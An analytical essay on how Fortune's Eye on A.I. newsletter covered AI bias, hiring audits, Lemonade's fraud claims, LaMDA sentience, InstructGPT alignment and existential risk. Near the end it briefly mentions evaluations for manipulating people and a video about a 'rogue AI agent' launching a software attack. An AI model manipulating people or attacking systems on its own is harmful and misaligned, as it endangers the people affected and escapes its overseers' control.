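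O'Brien (2021) reported for the Associated Press that HireVue itself welcomed the bill and that the Greater New York Chamber of Commerce expected it would not burden employers. Their approval is consistent with Stoyanovich's complaint that the bill required too little. The council passed it by 38 votes to 4, and it became law without the mayor's signature, with fines of up to $1,500 per violation (Brookings' *Why New York City is cracking down on AI in hiring*). Whether such a fine would deter a large employer depends mainly on how the city counts violations.

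Audits were also becoming a business. In May 2022, Fortune (2022) described a "sub-industry" of consultants and software vendors selling ways to detect and reduce bias, and reported that fear of bias had slowed the use of AI in many sectors. These firms profit from that fear, and an auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. Kahn did not discuss this conflict of interest when he praised HireVue for hiring an auditor.

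### Lemonade's deleted tweet

In May 2021 the insurer Lemonade boasted on Twitter that its AI could "pick up non-verbal cues" of fraud in the videos that customers record when they make a claim. Critics compared this to phrenology, the discredited practice of judging character from the shape of the skull. Two days later, Lemonade deleted the tweet and denied using emotion recognition or letting AI decline claims automatically. It said it used facial recognition only to find people who had filed claims under different identities, and that human investigators reviewed the flagged claims.

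In a separate article, *Insurance firm Lemonade backtracks on claims it uses A.I*, Vanian (2021) reported Lemonade's boast and retraction the same day. His first sentence goes too far in reporting that the company said it used AI to deny claims based on customers' facial characteristics, because the words he quotes from the tweet refer only to detecting signs of fraud. He also did little to test the retraction. Claims Journal (2021) noted that experts had told the news site Vice that emotion recognition was unreliable and inherently biased. The technology site Input wrote that the retraction contradicted Lemonade's filings with the American financial regulator.

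Even if Lemonade's explanation was accurate, it did not remove the risk of bias. If the face-matching software confuses dark-skinned people more often, it will wrongly flag more of them as possible fraudsters. Vanian had written about this weakness many times, but he did not connect it with Lemonade.

### Bias bounties and human reviewers

Software companies often offer bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find security flaws in their products. In raceAhead in February 2022, Vanian recommended using bounties to find bias in A.I. as well. He interviewed Camille François of the Algorithmic Justice League, a research and advocacy group that Buolamwini founded, which had just published a report on the idea. Twitter had already tried this on its automatic photo-cropping tool. Outsiders found, among other faults, that the tool cropped out people wearing turbans and hijabs (Vanian and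 McGirt, in *A strategy to minimize bias in A.I. that any company can use*).

François told companies that feared bad publicity, "Twitter did it, Twitter's fine." But Twitter had picked an easy case, as Vanian acknowledged. Researchers had already criticised the tool and Twitter had withdrawn it, so new faults could do little more damage. Outsiders could also test it with their own photographs. A job applicant sees one interview and perhaps one rejection, which is too little to reveal a pattern, so a bounty for hiring software would work only if the vendor gave outsiders access to its system or data. The headline's claim that "any company can use" the strategy is therefore too broad.

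The most common remedy for bias was to keep a "human in the loop", a person who supervises the system and can correct it. Vanian argued that this was not enough in *Fixing A.I.’s bias problems requires more than a ‘human in the loop’* (Vanian, 2022), a special monthly edition of Eye on A.I. published on 25 March 2022. He interviewed three NIST researchers about a new report on bias. The software can influence the person who is supposed to check it, as in a hypothetical example from Reva Schwartz, one of the researchers. A detective who receives a list of suspects from a machine-learning system may assume that the first person is the likeliest culprit, even if the list isn't ordered by likelihood.

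Apostol Vassilev, a NIST mathematician, described an older study of online advertisements for careers in science and technology. The organisers wanted men and women to see them equally often. In some countries, however, women make most household purchases, so they are more valuable to advertisers. The algorithm was designed to keep costs down, so it showed the job advertisements to more men. The bias came from the price of advertising, so a supervisor who looked only for prejudice in the data or the programmers would have missed it.

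Schwartz's example is the more damaging one for HireVue and Lemonade, because both sent difficult or suspicious cases to people. A Lemonade investigator who opens a flagged claim already knows the software has found something wrong with it. Vanian concluded that several teams would have to monitor a system continually, which he called "essentially an endless process". His advice is sensible but expensive, and he did not discuss how a small company could follow it. Vassilev also said too many questions remained open for NIST to write a standard, so auditors still had no agreed test.

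### Timnit Gebru and biased language models

Gebru, who co-wrote "Gender Shades", helped lead Google's research on AI ethics until December 2020. She had written a paper with Emily Bender and others about the dangers of large language models, and Google asked her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She said Google fired her after she objected and set conditions for staying. Google said that the paper did not meet its standards for publication and that it had accepted her resignation. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute to study AI independently of the large technology companies.

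Vanian covered the dispute in two sentences of a raceAhead piece about *Coded Bias*, a documentary that features both Gebru and Buolamwini. He wrote that Google had "ousted" Gebru amid allegations that it was trying to prevent publication of her research, and that Google disputed her claims (McGirt and Vanian (2021), in *Big tech’s algorithms are not color blind*). "Ousted" is closer to her version than to Google's, which he did not explain.

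Vanian returned to biased language models that November, after the Brainstorm A.I. conference. Stanford researchers had given GPT-3 the opening "Two Muslims walk into a" and found that it often continued with violence, in one case an attack on a synagogue with axes and a bomb. Vanian suggested that GPT-3's training text probably linked Muslims with violence far too often. He quoted Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, on the racism and sexism that models absorb from the web. He did not mention that she had led Google's AI ethics team with Gebru, or that Google had fired her that February.

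Mitchell thought companies could keep developing language models and align them with good values. Vanian warned of trouble if companies rushed the models into consumer chatbots before considering the ethical problems.

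## How did the newsletter describe the larger risks of AI before ChatGPT?

When Vanian and Kahn wrote about the risks of AI, they usually meant risks to the companies using it, such as fines, hacking and bad publicity. Kahn sometimes also asked whether AI could match human abilities, or how people could keep it doing what they intended. In the eight months before Vanian's last known issue, neither man led the newsletter with existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

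### Risks to the company

In *Using A.I. can be risky business*, an Eye on A.I. essay of 9 February 2021, Vanian (2021) told readers that the user data they had spent years collecting could now harm them. European and Californian privacy laws imposed heavy fines on companies that mishandled it. Alex Spinelli, chief technologist at the software company LivePerson, had cancelled AI projects because they conflicted with his beliefs about privacy. Nine days earlier, in a separate article, *Why companies are thinking twice about using artificial intelligence*, Vanian (2021) reported Spinelli's view that the riot at the US Capitol that January showed AI's potential dangers.

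The February essay also quotes Aza Raskin, co-founder of the non-profit Center for Humane Technology, who compared AI with climate change. Scientists had studied rising seas and other environmental problems separately for years before people saw them as one crisis, and Raskin thought people might come to see misinformation and surveillance the same way. Vanian turned this into a business argument by noting that it is hard to run a successful company during a civil war. That may have persuaded executives, but the argument works only if the harm reaches the company that caused it. A company that profits from spreading misinformation may suffer very little of that harm.

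In the 26 October 2021 newsletter, Andrew Anagnost, chief executive of the design-software company Autodesk, complained that online advertising had given AI a bad name and stressed that his own products were different (Vanian (2021), in *Avoiding A.I.’s bad reputation*). Vanian pointed out that Autodesk's new feature also tracked how people used the software, in order to suggest shortcuts. Anagnost replied that Autodesk did not pass the data to managers, who might use it to fire slow workers, though Autodesk could change that policy.

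Three months later Vanian wrote that most companies saw cybersecurity as their top AI risk, ahead of regulation, fairness and the difficulty of explaining a system's decisions. This overstated McKinsey's finding. In his example the company was again the victim, with a hacker stealing the sensitive information in its training data.

The newsletter covered jobs and war less often. On 15 September 2020, Vanian (2020), in *When it comes to A.I., worry about ‘job churn’*, argued that AI was more likely to move people between jobs than to eliminate jobs altogether. In the newsletter of 1 March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Kahn (2022), in *A.I. is on the front lines of the war in Ukraine*, expected both sides to use weapons with some autonomy, but not the swarms of "slaughterbots" that campaigners feared. Ukraine's Turkish TB2 drone could fly itself, he wrote, but a human operator decided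 whether to drop a bomb. Russia's Lancet drone could circle an area until it detected a type of target chosen in advance, then crash into it. Four weeks later, Kahn (2022), in *A.I. drones used in the Ukraine war raise fears of killer robots*, began a magazine article by describing another Russian weapon of this type that lay unexploded on a Kyiv street.

Kahn ended his March essay by warning that "we are all in danger" when the people who build a technology can't grasp how others might use it. He found AI researchers' discussion of the war naive, and compared the researchers unfavourably with the physicists who developed nuclear power and then led efforts to govern atomic weapons.

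### Human-level AI

The newsletter raised the question of human-level AI before its first issue, in a preview that Fortune published in March 2019. One item covered two books of interviews and essays by AI pioneers, *Architects of Intelligence* and *Possible Minds*. The pioneers disagreed about when computers would match human intelligence, and about whether neural networks would produce more breakthroughs or turn out to be a fad. The item quotes Kelsey Piper, who had reviewed the books for Vox, calling these disagreements essential to current policy decisions. The item also calls the books "frustrating" for not settling the matter.

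Kahn wrote about the subject at length in a January 2020 magazine cover story, which Fortune lists as "Inside big tech's quest for human-level A.I." Fortune's Data Sheet newsletter promoted the story by stressing the money to be made. Aric Jenkins quoted an analyst from the story on "the next great pool of wealth in technology" and asked readers to imagine missing the chance to monetise fire (Pressman and Jenkins (2020), in *A.I. is “the most important project humanity will ever work on”*).

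On 7 September 2021, Kahn wrote in Eye on A.I. about research that DeepMind, the London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had published on a simulated world called XLand. DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train software agents on a vast number of simple games in XLand, such as moving a coloured object to a particular place or hiding one from another player. The agents could then play new games without further training. DeepMind's earlier systems had beaten people at board games and Atari video games, but its researchers had to retrain them for each game. "This is the G in AGI," Chris Nicholson, chief executive of the AI company Pathmind, told Kahn, referring to artificial general intelligence, a single system that can perform most tasks at least as well as a person.

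Kahn (2021), in *Did DeepMind just make a big step toward more human-like A.I.?*, concluded that AGI might be years or decades away, or might never arrive, but that it suddenly seemed closer. He called it a "moonshot" and said that reaching the goal hardly mattered, because the attempt attracted talented staff and produced useful technology. DeepMind's agents could apply their skills only to new games in the same simulated world, which is far from most human tasks, and Kahn did call the research a "baby step". More importantly, he never considered what might go wrong if a company succeeded in building AGI.

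Vanian was less interested in the question. Two weeks later, he wrote that recent advances were unlikely to inspire science-fiction writers but would probably persuade executives and investors to keep paying for research (Vanian, 2021).

### Alignment and InstructGPT

On 27 January 2022, Kahn devoted a special monthly edition of Eye on A.I. to alignment, the problem of making an AI system do what people intend (Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*). He explained that a machine-learning system works out its own way to reach a goal, and that its creators often can't understand how it does so. He added that the problem gets harder as systems become more capable.

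His example came from Jan Leike, an OpenAI researcher. Someone who asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might get back a request to explain the big bang to a six-year-old. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict likely text, and one such request may well appear in a list of others. The reply therefore fit the system's training but didn't give the user the explanation they wanted.

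OpenAI's answer was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with extra training in three steps:

1. People wrote good answers to the kinds of prompts that customers used, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. Leike told Kahn that there were "a few tens of thousands" of these examples.
2. The model wrote several answers to the same prompt, and reviewers judged which were better. OpenAI used their choices to train a second network, called a reward model, to score answers. The gap between two scores is a prediction of what a reviewer would choose. If one answer scores 3 and another 1, the reward model predicts that the reviewer would pick the first about 88% of the time.
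3. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning. The language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and the training made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the model produced in step one discouraged it from finding strange text that happened to score well.

Kahn merged the last two steps. He wrote that InstructGPT gives whichever of its own answers it predicts a person would prefer, but the scoring takes place during training, and the finished model can simply write one answer. He also described InstructGPT as much smaller than GPT-3, with 1.5 billion variables. In the InstructGPT paper, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) describe three sizes, the smallest with 1.3 billion parameters and the largest with 175 billion, like GPT-3. Their main result was that reviewers preferred answers from the smallest model, which was trained on human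 preferences, to those from the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

Leike admitted that InstructGPT still ignored some instructions and produced false or toxic text, and that someone could easily teach it to be more racist. Kahn reported this, but he quoted only Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. An outsider might have pointed out that the method rewards answers reviewers like, which can include confident answers that are wrong. InstructGPT learned from people OpenAI chose to write and judge its answers, and The Decoder, a technology news site, later raised the question of whose values a system should follow.

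Kahn judged the result mainly as a product. Businesses wanted safe and trustworthy software, he wrote, and academic tests were a poor guide to what they needed. He was right to take an interest in the method, because OpenAI used almost the same one to train ChatGPT later that year. By August, OpenAI was also working on AI that helps people evaluate other AI (*Our approach to alignment research*, 2022). More recently, Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* described researchers who had become less worried. One of them, David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The article also warned that some of the biggest problems were far from solved.

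### The chatbot that an engineer thought was sentient

In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, told the Washington Post that LaMDA, a chatbot built on a large language model, had become sentient, or able to feel. Google said it had investigated and found no basis for his claim. The company had suspended him on full pay for leaking confidential information, and said he had also tried to hire a lawyer for the chatbot.

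Kahn (2022) first covered the story on 13 June in a separate article, *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*, which reported that almost all AI researchers on Twitter rejected the claim. The psychologist Gary Marcus called it "nonsense on stilts". He explained that LaMDA had learned patterns from human conversations, so it was no surprise that it could imitate one.

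The researchers disagreed about who was to blame for Lemoine's mistake. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, thought that people were confusing intelligence, creativity and consciousness, and that OpenAI's statements had not added to the confusion. Kahn noted that Sutskever had tweeted in February that large language models "may be slightly conscious". Emily Bender replied sarcastically to Brundage that a company claiming progress towards AGI apparently believed it had no effect on what people thought of chatbots.

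The next day, Kahn argued in his Eye on A.I. essay that researchers should abandon the Turing test (Kahn (2022), in *‘Sentient’ chatbot story*). The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine could count as intelligent if a person could not tell its side of a typed conversation from a human's. Kahn, drawing on Marcus, objected that people are too easy to fool. In the 1960s a simple program called ELIZA convinced some users that it was a psychotherapist, and in 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy fooled some judges, but neither program brought AGI any closer.

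Kahn's second objection was ethical. He argued that a test that rewards deception encourages companies to deceive. In 2018, Google had demonstrated its Duplex assistant by playing recordings of it making bookings with people who did not know they were talking to software. After criticism, the company promised that Duplex would identify itself. Kahn connected this with a newly published recommendation from OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs that companies should always tell people when they are dealing with AI.

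The ethical objection is convincing, but Lemoine is a poor example of the test's faults. He knew that LaMDA was a machine, so it had not fooled him in Turing's sense, and Turing was asking about intelligence, not feelings. The older examples are also weaker than Kahn suggests, since he conceded that ELIZA could not keep up a convincing conversation for long and that the 2014 contest was a "stripped-down version" of the test. Passing an easy test proves little, and a long conversation with a determined questioner would be much harder to pass.

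Kahn was also more certain in his essay than the experts he quoted further down the page. He wrote that they were "practically unanimous" that a chatbot built like LaMDA could never become sentient. But Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, said he had no idea what it would mean to program a computer to feel, or how anyone would check. His uncertainty is as much a reason to doubt anyone who claims to have ruled out sentience as it is to doubt Lemoine.

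Google later fired Lemoine. In March 2023 he said watching Microsoft's new chatbot was like seeing a train wreck "happen in real time" (Bove (2023), in *The fired Google engineer who thought its A.I. could be sentient*). That June, Fortune reported that DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman also wanted to replace the Turing test, which ChatGPT had made look outdated (Shin (2023), in *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated*).

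### A count of the headlines

Fortune's *Eye on AI* listing has 37 issues from 5 October 2021 to 24 May 2022, the date of Vanian's last known issue. The table groups them by the headline's main subject.

| Subject of the headline | Vanian | Kahn | Joint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business: adoption, data, staff, investment, the conference | 9 | 5 | 2 | 16 |
| Technology and research: robots, vehicles, language systems, games | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
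| Bias, ethics, regulation of products, reputation | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Cybersecurity | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| War and national policy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Alignment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All issues | 20 | 14 | 3 | 37 |

About two-thirds of the headlines are about business or the technology itself. Only one, by Kahn, is about alignment, and both men wrote more often about bias and ethics.

These numbers are rough. Some headlines would fit in two rows, and one that Fortune lists for 12 April 2022 contains only the claim that most executives are "clueless" about "this aspect" of AI. Headlines also leave out the short items. Under the headline about Ukraine, Kahn reported that Stuart Armstrong, a safety researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had left to start a company called Aligned AI. The same issue ends with an essay by Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, who thought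 current systems were about as likely to be conscious as plants but argued that people should risk wrongly attributing sentience rather than wrongly denying it. Below his essay on the Turing test, Kahn described how OpenAI had trained a model to criticise its own summaries, which helped human reviewers find mistakes they might have missed. Someone who read Kahn's issues to the end would therefore have known that people were working on AI safety, but would have learned little about why some of them feared a catastrophe.

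### After ChatGPT

On 26 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out, Kahn led a special edition of Eye on A.I. with the dangers of advanced AI. He wrote that concerns about existential risk were "becoming harder to ignore" (Kahn (2023), in *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety*). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had left Google to speak freely and now believed that people might accidentally build a dangerous superintelligence within two decades. Students had picketed a talk in London by OpenAI's Sam Altman.

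Kahn also wrote that in a 2022 survey, about half of researchers at leading laboratories saw a greater than 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, while a quarter put the chance at zero. He apparently meant a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which questioned people who had published at two large machine-learning conferences, many of whom did not work at leading laboratories. The respondents' median estimate was 5%.

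Kahn also reported that some experts thought such dangers too remote to consider, and that some suspected technology companies of using them to advertise their products and distract regulators from bias, underpaid data workers and other existing harms. He was not sure who was right, but he argued that if the chance of extinction was above zero, at least a few capable people should be working to prevent it.

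Most of the issue describes a paper by researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several non-profits. They proposed that companies and outside auditors test new models for nine dangerous abilities, including cyberattacks, manipulating people and building other AI systems. Kahn welcomed the plan but thought the most sensible course might be to stop developing more powerful systems until researchers knew how to control them. He had suggested nothing like that in his 2021 essay on XLand.

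By July 2024 he had partly returned to his earlier view. *AI could deliver us a superpowered future* (Kahn, 2024), which introduced his book *Mastering AI* in the newsletter, called the existential danger "remote" but not zero. Kahn wanted some effort to go into removing it, as long as this did not crowd out work on more immediate problems. He listed many such problems, including lower wages, fraud, greater inequality and the loss of memory and writing skills among people who depend on AI.

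The newsletter has kept covering both kinds of danger. Sharon Goldman led a May 2026 issue with the backlash against AI data centres. In October 2026, Fortune's Eye on AI page was promoting a video series with one episode about "AI Doomers" and another about a student who stopped a "rogue AI agent" from launching a software attack.

Critics could argue that the newsletter overlooked the most important risk until ChatGPT made it fashionable. Hinton changed his mind because of newer models that Kahn could not have foreseen, but Kahn's own work already contained other warning signs. In 2021 he told readers that Google's parent company had put billions of dollars into a laboratory whose stated aim was AGI, but he treated that aim chiefly as a way to recruit staff and produce useful by-products.

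The argument for the newsletter's earlier emphasis on bias, surveillance and careless handling of data is that these problems were already hurting people and Fortune's readers could do something about them. An executive can refuse to buy an untested hiring tool but has little influence over how DeepMind trains its agents. Kahn took a similar position in 2024, putting present problems first and existential risk second.

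The second view is right about the order of priority, but it does not excuse the XLand essay for leaving out what might go wrong. A paragraph on that would not have displaced any reporting on bias. The two subjects also overlap more than the newsletter made clear. Vanian's March 2022 issue described an advertising algorithm that showed science jobs to more men than women because that was cheaper. This fits Kahn's definition of an alignment problem, but Vanian presented it only as bias, two months after Kahn had explained alignment to the same readers.
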